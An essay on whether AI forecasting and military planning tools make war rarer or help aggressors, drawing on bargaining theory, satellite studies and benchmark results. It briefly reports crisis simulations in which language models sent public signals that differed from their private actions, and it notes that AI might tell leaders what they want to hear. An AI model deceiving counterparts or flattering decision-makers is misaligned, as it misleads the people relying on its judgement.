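# AI Strategic Foresight in the Hands of Reckless or Aggressive Actors

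## What AI foresight tools are and why their users' aims matter

AI foresight tools are software that helps people decide what to do by anticipating what might happen. Some estimate the probability of future events. Others write scenarios, play the opponent in a simulated crisis, or compare plans by running each one many times in a model of the world. Strategic foresight means using these methods to choose a course of action when opponents or partners have plans of their own. The tools improved quickly between 2024 and 2026, and armed forces have begun to try them.

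A government that uses such a system to learn that a war would be ruinous can also use it to find a war that would succeed. Both uses involve nearly the same calculation, which is to estimate the chance of winning, the losses and the rival's likely response, then compare the result with staying at peace. What the government does with the answer depends on what it wants and how much it minds harming others.

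Many people who study existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, think the present period is unusually dangerous because people can build technologies able to end civilisation but have not yet learned to manage them. A common hope among them is that better collective reasoning might end this period, which is why Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, want to speed up AI forecasting. They also warn that some coordination tools could help small cliques take and keep power. Forecasting raises a similar worry because the tools are already spreading. Hanania, in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, describes Autocast, a tool from the forecasting platform Metaculus that takes almost any question. On a livestream, he and a Metaculus director asked it for the probability of a war between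 the United States and China. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to fulfil the hope, because the tools must lower the total risk even after states, firms and groups with bad aims have them.

### How the tools work

Probabilistic forecasting is the easiest of these methods to score. A forecaster gives a probability, such as a 20% chance that two states will exchange fire by June, and someone later checks it against what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so lower is better. Good forecasts also need calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About one in five of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 20% will happen.

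An AI forecasting system is usually an ordinary language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, run inside a program that leads it through a long research process. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) calls this program a scaffold. The system built by Cassi AI, one of the strongest, splits a question into sub-questions, searches for recent documents and filters out the irrelevant ones. Several models then produce forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to reach the final number. The instructions can be simple. In the prompt for its test bots, Metaculus asks for the time left, the outcome if nothing changes and a short scenario for each possible answer, and adds that the world changes slowly most of the time.

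Scenario generation turns that small step in the prompt into a product. In Hurriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, a cofounder of the forecasting start-up Mantic, describes systems that write their own questions about the future and assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. Mantic supplies a large American company with scenarios for how regulation in its sector may develop, and has worked for the British government.

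A simulated adversary is a model that plays the other side. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models act as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. On each turn a model assessed the situation, forecast the rival's next move with a stated level of confidence, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once, so each had to predict the other. Claude Sonnet 4 won every open-ended game against the other two models but only a third of its games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of the open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. Each model played only 12 games against the others, but a planner who used one of them to stand in for a real enemy would have learned different lessons depending on which model it was and whether the scenario had a deadline.

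The remaining kind of tool compares courses of action, the military term for the candidate plans a staff prepares for its commander. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* describes a demonstration by Palantir, a US defence contractor, that used Anthropic's chatbot Claude. An analyst sees unusual enemy activity and asks what unit it might be, and the chatbot suggests an armoured battalion. When the analyst asks for courses of action, the chatbot lists an airstrike, long-range artillery and a ground team as options, which the analyst can send to a commander for approval. Software like this is a decision-support system, which gives a decision-maker assessments, forecasts or options but does not make the decision.

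### How good the forecasts are

AI forecasters are usually compared with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that makes this comparison. An earlier FRI update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the humans ahead by 0.017 Brier points, about a year of AI progress, and projected parity for November 2026. Parity probably came sooner. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and several AI systems. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind, while researchers usually want less than 0.05 before they claim a difference. These results don't prove that the systems equal superforecasters,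 and FRI itself says only that parity is "likely".

There are two good reasons for caution when comparing AI with superforecasters. First, FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has relied on statistical extrapolation since. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares ever-improving AI with a fixed human baseline, a point FRI concedes among its own caveats. Second, when ForecastBench takes questions from prediction platforms, it gives entrants the current market price along with the question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none had reliably beaten it. The superforecasters' median did not reliably beat it either, so the problem is not specific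 to AI, but parity on market questions is weaker evidence of independent judgement than it sounds.

Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments avoid the frozen baseline because professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions in the same months, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. In spring 2026, a team of ten professionals faced a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions. The bots trailed by 1.25 points a question, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. In the second quarter of 2025, they had trailed by 20.03. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the newest result, in which the bots were 0.26 points behind, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. In February, Metaculus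 (2026) published projections in which AI would pass its professionals by mid-2027, and the results since then have not contradicted them.

An AI system also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. It competed against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth. One contest proves little, but the result is consistent with the other evidence. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) writes that he now thinks the best language models are close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions, though a year earlier he had written that they could not compete. He also works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, which may bear on his view.

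Most of this evidence concerns short-range questions with public answers, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Someone choosing between plans needs a conditional forecast, such as how likely a rival is to mobilise if we blockade its port. More precisely, they need a causal forecast, because states tend to blockade ports when war is already near, and mobilisation might follow a blockade without the blockade having caused it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that when FRI tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts consulted for the article thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. FRI is now using Freeciv, a free strategy game, to study causal forecasts,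 because a researcher can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows, which is impossible with a real war. So far, the tools have proved themselves at predicting whether an event will happen, but much less at predicting the effects of a decision, which is what both peacemakers and aggressors most need to know.

### Planning systems in military trials

Armed forces are already developing these tools despite that gap. The best-known American project is Thunderforge, run by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. Scale AI, a contractor on the project, builds planning software from AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) gives the company's account of the design, in which agents would run thousands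 of physics-based simulations overnight, test the assumptions behind each course of action and give the commander an analysis weighted by probability. By contrast, the company says, today's printed plans take two years to write and are often out of date before they are printed.

By October 2026, staff at US Pacific Command and US European Command were using the technology, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a Breaking Defense report. According to the same report, planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with output at least as good, in tests by an unnamed "leading defense research organization". Scale AI advertises the same figure in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a page it sponsored to promote an eBook, so the figure is best treated as a vendor's claim. Even if accurate, it measures only the speed of staff work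 and does not show whether the plans would succeed more often or whether their forecasts are accurate.

US Space Command ran a more modest trial on 18–21 November 2025. More than 70 leaders took part, and four teams used three AI tools to draft options for the command's 2026 campaign order, according to *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026). Staff loaded the tools with doctrine and manuals, then checked the output. Other services are moving the same way. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports a senior Air Force official's prediction on 30 November that AI will transform military wargames. US forces also used AI in the 2026 war with Iran. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) accepts that AI can support and even emulate parts of operational planning but argues against relying on it uncritically.

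All of these examples are American or allied, because those are the programmes with public records. Hurriyet Daily News quoted Veniamin Veselovsky, a cofounder of Preseen, as saying he was "a little bit scared" that Russia or China might have better systems, but he gave no evidence that they do.

### Aggressive and reckless users

Aggressive and reckless users may respond differently to the same forecast. An aggressive actor judges the odds well but is willing to harm others for gain, while a reckless actor takes dangerous gambles because it misjudges the odds or discounts the losses. A ruler who invades a neighbour that his army can beat is aggressive. If he invades because flatterers have promised him an easy victory, he is reckless, and an accurate forecast might stop him. The same forecast would help an aggressive ruler choose when to attack. Many governments are a mixture of the two,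 and a reckless government that does not care about its losses will not change course on learning how large they are.

The forecasts an attacker needs also depend on its reason for attacking. A state that starts a preemptive war believes the other side is about to attack, so it has to judge intentions over days or weeks. Preventive war begins because the attacker expects to be weaker later and prefers to fight now, which requires forecasting relative power over years. The US government presented its 2003 invasion of Iraq as preemptive, though many scholars class it as preventive because no Iraqi attack was imminent. Either kind of war can open with a first strike, an attack meant to destroy the other side's ability to respond before that side acts. The forecasting record described above consists almost entirely of short-range questions, so it provides very little evidence of how well AI could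 predict the long shifts in power behind preventive wars.

### When knowledge favours the defender

Military thinkers use the term "offence-defence balance" for how easy it is to attack compared with defending, given the means that both sides have. In 1914, for example, trenches and machine guns made attacking difficult. The idea can also be applied to knowledge. A symmetric capability helps harmful and protective users equally, while a defence-dominant one, when both sides have it, helps those preventing harm more than those causing it.

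Whether publishing dangerous knowledge helps attackers or defenders more depends on what each side can do with it, and how fast. When a flaw in widely used software becomes public, attackers can exploit it, but the maker can also send every user a fix that eventually closes the opening. A recipe for a pathogen that no vaccine can stop is worse to publish, because defenders have no quick way to use it.

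Suppose a forecast gives an invasion a 60% chance of success. If the target sees the forecast in time, it can find allies, fortify the border or make a deal. The invader might use the same system to search a dozen neighbours for the one least able to resist. The forecast alone does not determine which use will matter more.

### What a forecast changes in a bargain

The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard way to think about this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon asked why they fail to find it.

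Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would cost each side 0.1 of the prize. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and B prefers any share above 0.3, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. In general, this range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*, where *p* is A's chance of winning and *a* and *b* are A's and B's costs, so its width is the total cost of the war. The model assumes that the sides can divide the prize and that neither enjoys risk for its own sake.

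A few changes to the numbers show why the user's aims matter. If A is reckless and believes its chance of winning is 0.9, it will refuse anything below 0.8, B will offer no more than 0.7, and they will fight. An accurate forecast would prevent that war if A believed it. But if A had underrated its chance at 0.4, it would have accepted as little as 0.3, and with an accurate forecast it would hold out for 0.5. That need not lead to war, but it would let the stronger state extract more by threat. And if A's ruler ignores the costs of war and expects it to bring him domestic prestige worth 0.2, he will want at least 0.8, more than B will offer, however good his forecasts are.

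Fearon found two main reasons why states that calculate well may still fail to reach a settlement. One is private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve that the other side doesn't. Suppose A has a secret weapon that raises its true chance of winning to 0.85, while B still believes it is 0.6. A wants at least 0.75, and B will give at most 0.7. A could reveal the weapon, but B might then find a counter to it. If A only claims to have a weapon, B has no reason to believe it, because a weak A would make the same claim. Better forecasting could narrow such gaps if B's system can infer what A is hiding.

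The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have reason to break it. If B is growing stronger, A may doubt that B will still honour today's split in ten years, and may prefer to fight while it has the advantage. The two sides can go to war even if they agree on every probability, and a clearer forecast of B's rise does not make B's promise more believable.

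## The view that better foresight makes aggression rarer

The hopeful view of AI foresight is that it could prevent wars that both sides expect to win. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two states disagree about their relative strength, and end when fighting has brought them to agree. Political scientists call this kind of disagreement mutual optimism. If both governments could learn the likely result from a forecast, they could reach agreement without fighting.

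Fearon's model shows how much agreement this takes. Suppose again that war costs each side 0.1 of a prize worth 1. A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, and B puts its own at 0.6. They cannot both be right, because the two chances must add up to 1. A wants at least 0.7 of the prize and B wants at least 0.5, so no split will satisfy both. If better forecasts bring the estimates down to 0.65 and 0.45, A will accept 0.55 and B will accept 0.35, and they can make a deal. Both are still slightly too confident, but their estimates exceed 1 by only 0.1, which is less than the war's total cost of 0.2.

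Fearon pointed out that rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so mutual optimism has to come from secrets or bad judgement. AI forecasting ought to help more with bad judgement than with secrets, because the other side is trying to keep those hidden.

### Surprise, warning and satellites

Attackers often depend on surprise, which is another reason to expect foresight to help defenders more than attackers. An attacker already knows when and where it will strike, so a correct forecast of the attack gives new information only to the target.

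Reconnaissance satellites are the nearest historical test because they gave some governments far better information about their rivals. Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, argues that the satellites ended the intelligence shortage of the early Cold War. In 1961, for example, satellite photographs helped show US officials that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than they had feared.

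In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) studied how often pairs of states entered high-casualty militarised disputes between 1950 and 2010. These are clashes in which states threaten or use force and many people die. Such disputes were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was strongest when both did. In an article for the Lowy Institute, Early and Gartzke say that even after they accounted for power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries, states with satellites were less likely to be attacked.

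Early and Gartzke argue that satellites make war less likely even when a potential attacker has them, even though they also help it find targets. Most spying works only while it is secret. A government that discovers a gap in a rival's defences cannot mention it in negotiations, because the rival would close it, so it is tempted to attack through the gap instead. Satellites, however, keep working even when everyone knows about them. The attacker knows that the target is watching, and the target has less reason to strike first out of fear of a surprise attack. When one side has an advantage that both can see and neither can undo, the weaker side usually makes concessions.

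This explanation makes the study better evidence about forecasts that both sides can see than about secret ones. A general staff would probably keep its AI forecasts secret, so a forecast that revealed a rival's weakness would be more like a spy's discovery than a satellite everyone knows about. The study also counts bloody disputes rather than concessions, so a state that used its visible advantage to take territory by threat alone would not appear in the data as an aggressor.

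States with satellites also differ from other states in ways that are hard to separate from the effect of the satellites. *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes* counts only two players in satellite spying for all but a few years of the Cold War. Adding China from the mid-1970s makes just three pairs of states that both had satellites, and all three countries had nuclear weapons. It is hard to control for nuclear weapons statistically, because almost no satellite powers lacked them. The superpowers might have avoided a major war with each other even without satellites.

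The evidence from individual cases is mixed. Iraq was buying French satellite images when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and France stopped selling them only after the invasion. As companies prepared to sell sharper images to a wider market, the Carnegie Endowment (1999), an American think tank, judged that the effect would depend on who used them and how. Early and Gartzke write in Good Authority that they ran a limited test on commercial imagery and found some evidence that it also reduces aggression.

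They wrote that article shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and suggested that Vladimir Putin might hesitate at the size of the force he would need without surprise, but he invaded anyway. They later replied in 360info that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails, and that American and British warnings had forced Russian commanders to adjust their plans. One war can't refute a statistical tendency, but this one does expose a limitation they had already noted, that satellites show what an army is doing but not why. Satellites also could not correct Moscow's apparent belief that Ukraine would fall quickly. Supporters of AI foresight can fairly answer that the new tools are designed to judge intentions and likely outcomes.

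Once fighting has begun, good information on both sides may also make attacks less rewarding. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, each army's detailed knowledge of the battlefield in Ukraine reduced opportunities for breakouts and feints.

### Why AI might help defenders more

On this view, AI favours defenders because attackers need more detailed predictions. A defender can use AI to watch for signs of mobilisation and to plan how to spread its forces against many possible attacks. Both uses make defence cheaper and a successful surprise less likely. An attacker needs to predict in detail how the target will respond, which requires data that the target guards closely. The attacker may spot a momentary weakness, but its prediction will soon be out of date if the target starts moving its forces unpredictably.

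AI could also make peace more attractive by making agreements cheaper to monitor. Two states might agree to pull their artillery back from a border for six months, have software check images of the area every day, and then renegotiate. Governments now often avoid such narrow, short agreements because the talks and inspections cost too much. Citizens might use similar tools to check a leader's promise that a war would be short, though leaders could also use them to argue for the war more persuasively.

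There are several reasons to doubt this case. Governments advertise their defensive systems to deter enemies and hide their offensive ones, so anyone relying on public sources will find too much evidence for a defensive advantage. Small states have fewer forces to move about unpredictably, so AI could make them easier for a great power to attack. AI might also give both governments a more realistic idea of who would win, and the small state might then concede without a war. Two great powers would probably learn less about each other, because both are good at hiding what matters.

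Being wrong about this is more dangerous when nuclear weapons are involved. If AI could locate a rival's hidden missiles, it would threaten the rival's secure second strike, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. But an attacker could not safely test such a forecast, and the rival could build more missiles or hide them better. That makes a deliberate attack less likely, but it might not reassure the rival.

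### Truth as a defensive weapon

A more general argument is that truth helps good causes more than bad ones. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls reasoned argument an "asymmetric weapon", one that is stronger in the hands of the good side. Violence, rhetoric and documentaries are symmetric because they work equally well for either side, so people who rely on them can win only by luck. Reasoned debate is slow and works only on people who take part in good faith, but when done properly it can prove only true things, so over many arguments it should favour whoever is right.

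The same reasoning applies to a government that wants to start a foolish war. It has to persuade generals, allies and often voters that the war will go well, and good public forecasts would make that harder. The argument is much weaker against an aggressor whose invasion would succeed, because accurate forecasts would support its case. In a comment on *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, Dan, from the Center for Applied Rationality, distinguishes productivity tricks from techniques that help people get more done only where getting more done is a good idea. By that standard, a forecasting tool would favour peace if it led governments to abandon wars more often than it helped them fight more successful ones.

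Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, applies a similar idea to technology. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that people are safer and freer where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland. He uses "info defense" to mean protection when people find it hard to agree who the attacker is, as in disputes over misinformation. In his 2025 follow-up, *d/acc*, he praises prediction markets and Community Notes, the system on the social network X that adds corrections to posts when people who usually disagree find them helpful. He thinks prediction markets are useful both among people who cooperate and among adversaries.

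He illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Prediction markets give a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases, and cautious people begin to avoid risky venues. The outbreak dies out within two months, largely because people already have air filters and portable virus detectors. The forecast is useful because these defences are ready. A small state that learned of a coming invasion but had no allies or weapons would be much worse off.

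Buterin judges defensive technology by whether it keeps people safe without assuming that good people are in charge. A public prediction market could meet that standard, but a planning system available only to a military's general staff probably would not. He has warned that AI could let a tiny elite control a whole country, and he considers militaries the most likely to be responsible for a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI. His argument therefore supports spreading public information tools, but it gives little reason to feel reassured about military ones.

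### Seeing the crisis from the other side

States can also go to war because each mistakes the other's fear for aggression. One state moves troops to protect itself, its neighbour thinks it is preparing to attack and responds in kind, and the first state takes the response as proof of hostility. The international relations scholars Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argue that AI could help leaders understand how an adversary sees such a crisis. A president might ask a system how a rival would interpret a planned military exercise, and what the rival would do if it were frightened rather than greedy. In 2025, the political scientist Sarah Kreps also argued that AI could reduce miscalculation.

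There is little direct evidence that better foresight makes aggression rarer. Whyte ran two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals, some without AI, some with AI as an adviser and some with AI in charge of decisions. According to Virginia Commonwealth University, participants hesitated and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge, but behaved much as people usually do in a crisis when it was only a tactical aid. Hesitation might prevent a rash attack, but it appeared when AI had the authority to decide, and that is not the arrangement Holmes and Wheeler want.

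Leaders will also need to understand the systems that advise their rivals. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that gaps in intelligence about an adversary's algorithms make escalation more likely, but only once the states are already fighting below the nuclear threshold. This gives the hopeful view some support, since better knowledge of a rival's software might keep such fighting from escalating.

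### Tools for reaching agreement

Some proposed tools go beyond forecasting and address the two obstacles to settlement that Fearon identified. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, in work published through the research organisation Forethought, suggest negotiation systems that could process private information in confidence. Two governments might each tell a sealed system the worst deal they would accept, and learn only whether any deal would satisfy both. That would reduce the risk of revealing a secret weapon, though either side could still lie to the system to try to get a better deal.

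Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose addressing commitment problems with AI arms inspectors that could check compliance without leaking other secrets, and perhaps with systems that have the power to enforce parts of a treaty. Inspection helps when a state fears hidden cheating, but it helps less against a rising state that could break the deal openly. Enforcing the deal would then require real power over that state. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also warn that governments or groups might race to use commitment tools to make their threats more credible and extort others.

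They argue that small changes in timing could matter if they let a protective tool arrive before the danger it is meant to address. Developers could speed up such tools by collecting examples of past decision errors, building tests of negotiation quality or earning a reputation for reliability. A developer can often do this alone, whereas delaying a dangerous tool may require wide agreement.

AI could also make people's understanding worse. It might produce many plausible errors or give leaders the answers they want, and governments could use it deliberately to deceive. Either trend could reinforce itself, because people with good information find it easier to recognise reliable tools, while people with bad information may come to distrust them. A ruler might even keep accurate forecasts of a war for himself and give the public false ones, so that the people who might have stopped him would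 not know the odds.

### Whether both sides must trust the same forecaster

Rival governments are unlikely to trust the same forecaster, especially if it was built in one of their countries, but they may not need to. In the example above, the two estimates only had to be close enough that the losses from war outweighed the remaining disagreement. Two good systems built separately should often produce estimates that close if they use the same public evidence. Even if both systems made the same mistake, a deal would still be possible, because a settlement depends more on the two sides agreeing about the odds than on their being right.

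Rival governments can also come to trust an AI system's forecasts by checking its record. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that AI systems with strong track records could help parties reach similar expectations. Each government could test a system on thousands of questions unrelated to their dispute. Good results would be stronger evidence that the system can predict next month's troop movements than that it can predict the outcome of a major war, since major wars are rare and differ greatly.

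Rivals could also agree on a method before they know the answer. Alexander describes two teams of researchers who had reached opposite conclusions about whether correcting a false belief strengthens it. The four researchers designed a larger study together, checked the results independently, and found that it generally did not. Governments could try something similar through a joint institution, although they have much stronger reasons to cheat than academics do.

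Overconfidence might even help joint forecasts get started. In a parable of Alexander's, a psychiatrist and her deluded patient each believe that the other is the patient, and both agree to take the same medicine because each expects it to cure the other. Two mutually optimistic governments might likewise accept a joint forecast because each expects the forecast to show the other its strength. A government would refuse if it knew it was bluffing, created uncertainty on purpose, or had plans that depended on a secret weapon.

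## The view that foresight serves whatever aims its user has

A less hopeful view is that foresight helps people pursue whatever goals they already have. A forecast can show a general that an attack through the hills would probably succeed and one along the coast would not, but it does not settle whether he should attack. AI researchers make a similar claim about machines, called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal.

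### Better decisions by institutions with bad aims

Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, have argued about this problem mostly without war in mind. One of their causes is "improving institutional decision-making", which covers forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and other ways to help governments and companies reason better. *Improving decision making in key institutions*, a profile by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that powerful institutions have so much influence over global risks that even small improvements could matter a great deal. It lists a lower chance of great-power conflict as a possible benefit, and suggests defence ministries and intelligence agencies as places to work. It discusses several objections, such as how hard it is to change a bureaucracy, but not the objection that an institution with bad aims would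 become better at pursuing them. Its reading list does include an essay on that problem.

Critics of the cause start from a rough model that estimates the good an institution does by multiplying how well its aims match the common good by how well it makes decisions. Suppose aims are scored from −1 to 1 and decision quality from 0 to 1. If a health agency with aims of 0.8 raises its decision quality from 0.3 to 0.6, the good it does doubles from 0.24 to 0.48. A violent regime with aims of −0.8 would double the harm it does by making the same improvement. This is why the critics want to know who will use a forecasting tool before they call it progress, though the model leaves out a great deal, including how powerful each institution is.

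Some people who work on the cause accept this view. The Effective Institutions Project separates changing an institution's aims from helping it achieve them, and warns that the latter can benefit the institution while harming the world. Its method for choosing projects includes a separate estimate of the risk of making things worse. The project's *A landscape analysis of institutional improvement* later describes the aim of such help more narrowly, as making a "well-intentioned institution" more likely to succeed.

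MichaelA and JustinShovelain (2020), in *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power*, come closest to drawing the distinction between reckless and aggressive actors. They count forecasting as part of intelligence, and argue that raising an actor's intelligence can do harm if its benevolence is below some threshold. Better information might correct dangerous plans that are "misguided", but it helps those that are "well-guided towards bad goals" succeed. The threshold depends on the kind of knowledge. For example, a selfish government might safely learn more about which global problems matter most, but not about biotechnology. They still think it is safer to give people intelligence than power, because intelligence can change which plan a person chooses, while power only helps carry it out.

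Supporters of general-purpose tools can reply that most institutions exist to benefit somebody and few set out to do harm, so better decisions everywhere might still be good on balance. New tools also spread through professional networks, so well-meaning institutions may get them first if well-meaning people run those networks. But the average institution matters less if a few can do most of the harm, as seems likely with war. Armed forces were already testing AI planning systems in 2025, so peaceful institutions do not have a long head start. An institution with few scruples also has more plans to choose from, so a tool for comparing plans is more useful to it.

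### A gamble with and without foresight

A simple example shows how the effect of foresight depends on the user. An actor can attack or stay at peace. A successful attack is worth 1 to the actor, a failed attack -1, and peace 0. An attack would succeed in 40% of situations, but without foresight the actor can't tell which ones.

An aggressive actor with good calibration knows that its chance of winning is 40%. Attacking is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so it never attacks. With perfect foresight, it attacks only in the 40% of situations where it will win, and gains 0.4 per situation on average. A reckless actor believes its chance is 70%, so it always attacks, expecting to gain 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 each time but actually losing 0.2 on average. If it trusts perfect foresight, it too attacks only in the 40% of situations where it will win. Both actors then behave identically, but foresight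 has made the reckless one attack less often and the aggressive one more often.

So far the example includes only the attacker's gains and losses. Suppose a successful attack also does 3 units of harm to other people, such as the inhabitants of a conquered province, and a failed one does 1 unit because the defenders stop it early. A successful attack is then a net loss of 2 for the world, even though the attacker's forecast was right. The table gives the results for 100 situations.

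| | Attacks without foresight | Attacks with perfect foresight | Harm to others without foresight | Harm to others with perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive actor | 0 | 40 | 0 | 120 |
| Reckless actor | 100 | 40 | 180 | 120 |

Foresight can therefore make attacks rarer and still increase the harm. If half the actors in the 100 situations are reckless, there are 50 attacks without foresight and 40 with it. Only 20 of the 50 succeed, so together the 50 do 90 units of harm, while all 40 attacks made with foresight succeed and do 120. If failed attacks did as much harm as successful ones, perhaps because they turned into long wars, foresight would reduce the total from 150 to 120. Whether better forecasting would help depends on how many potential attackers are reckless and whether failed attacks are worse for everyone else than successful ones.

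Real forecasts are imperfect, which makes the example less reassuring. A system that predicts success or failure might be right 65% of the time in either case. When it predicts success, the aggressive actor's chance of winning rises from 40% to about 55%, so it attacks. When it predicts failure, the reckless actor's estimate of its chance falls only from 70% to about 56%, so it attacks anyway. With these numbers, forecasts enable the aggressive actor once they are more than 60% accurate, but they don't restrain the reckless one until they are more than 70% accurate. A moderately good system is therefore worse than no system or a perfect one. Which effect appears first depends on how overconfident the reckless actor is. If it believed its chance was only 55%, forecasts would restrain it at a lower accuracy than they would need to enable the aggressive actor.

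The example leaves out the target's response. It also assumes that people use forecasts sensibly, which is doubtful.

### Leaders who gain from bad wars

Leaders decide whether a state goes to war, and they may gain from a war that is bad for their country. If success brings a gain of *G*, failure brings a loss of *L*, and the chance of success is *p*, an attacker gains on average when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). With a gain and a loss of 1 each, the threshold is 50%. A ruler who gets the full gain from victory but suffers only half the loss from defeat has a threshold of 0.5/1.5, or about 33%. At a 40% chance of success he will attack, although his country loses 0.2 on average. He looks reckless to his citizens, but he hasn't misjudged the odds, and a better estimate of the average chance of success would not change his mind.

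Political scientists call one version of this "gambling for resurrection". A leader about to lose office has little more to lose from a defeat, so he takes a risk that might save him. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, treat it as a principal-agent problem, in which one person acts on behalf of others whose interests differ from his own. They argue the problem is especially acute in foreign interventions because the head of state knows much more than the public. Hein Goemans and Mark Fey (2009), in *Risky but Rational*, explain how political institutions can make war a rational gamble for a leader.

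Suppose a president has a 10% chance of staying in office if there is peace. He could instead start a war that he has a 30% chance of winning. Victory would keep him in office, and defeat would certainly remove him. An accurate forecast of 30% gives him a reason to fight. A more detailed forecast might stop him, but only if it showed that his chance of victory in his situation was below 10%. Calibrated forecasts are therefore not enough to restrain a leader like this. They also have to distinguish the wars he would win from the wars he would lose, and even then he will fight the ones he can win.

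Diversionary war is harder to prevent by forecasting. A dictator who fears unrest may start a war so that people rally around him, and even a losing war might give him an excuse to arrest his rivals and tighten his control. If he expects to benefit whether he wins or loses, no forecast of the result gives him a reason to stop. Even if an AI system told the public what he was doing, he might not change his decision. The same problem can arise without a dictator. A party may support a war because it wins votes, or a ministry because it brings a larger budget, and neither has to consider whether the war is good for the country.

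These gambles can fail for the leader as well. Argentina's military rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 amid protests and an economic crisis, and General Galtieri lost power within days of Argentina's surrender. A good forecast of his own fall might have deterred him more than a forecast of the country's losses. But a leader can also use such a forecasting system to find out which war would most help him stay in office.

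Leaders can also choose bad wars because the harm falls on soldiers, taxpayers and victims who often live abroad. The economist Christopher Blattman, interviewed by McAlvany (2022) in *Why We Fight*, says that an unchecked leader with a private interest in war will construct a narrative to pursue it. On this account, giving better forecasts only to the leader could make matters worse, because it would widen the advantage in information that Downs and Rocke describe. Giving the same forecasts to a parliament that can refuse to fund the war would make a bad war less likely, provided its members did not expect to gain from it themselves.

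### Whether more foresight eventually favours defence

A tool that serves any aim may not help attackers and defenders equally. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah consider AI broadly neutral between offence and defence in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and say the outcome depends on how people build, deploy and control it. They add that attackers often have the easier task, since exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. But the advantage may change as both sides get more of the same capability.

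In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model invasions and cyberattacks in which both sides increase their investment together. These increases help the attacker at first and the defender later. An army too small to cover its border leaves gaps, and a small increase on both sides mainly gives the attacker more troops to send through them. Once the defender has enough troops to hold the whole border, the gaps disappear. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the example of the Maginot Line, fortifications that France did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Germany's 1940 invasion plan took advantage of the gap. With twice the resources on both sides, France might have closed it.

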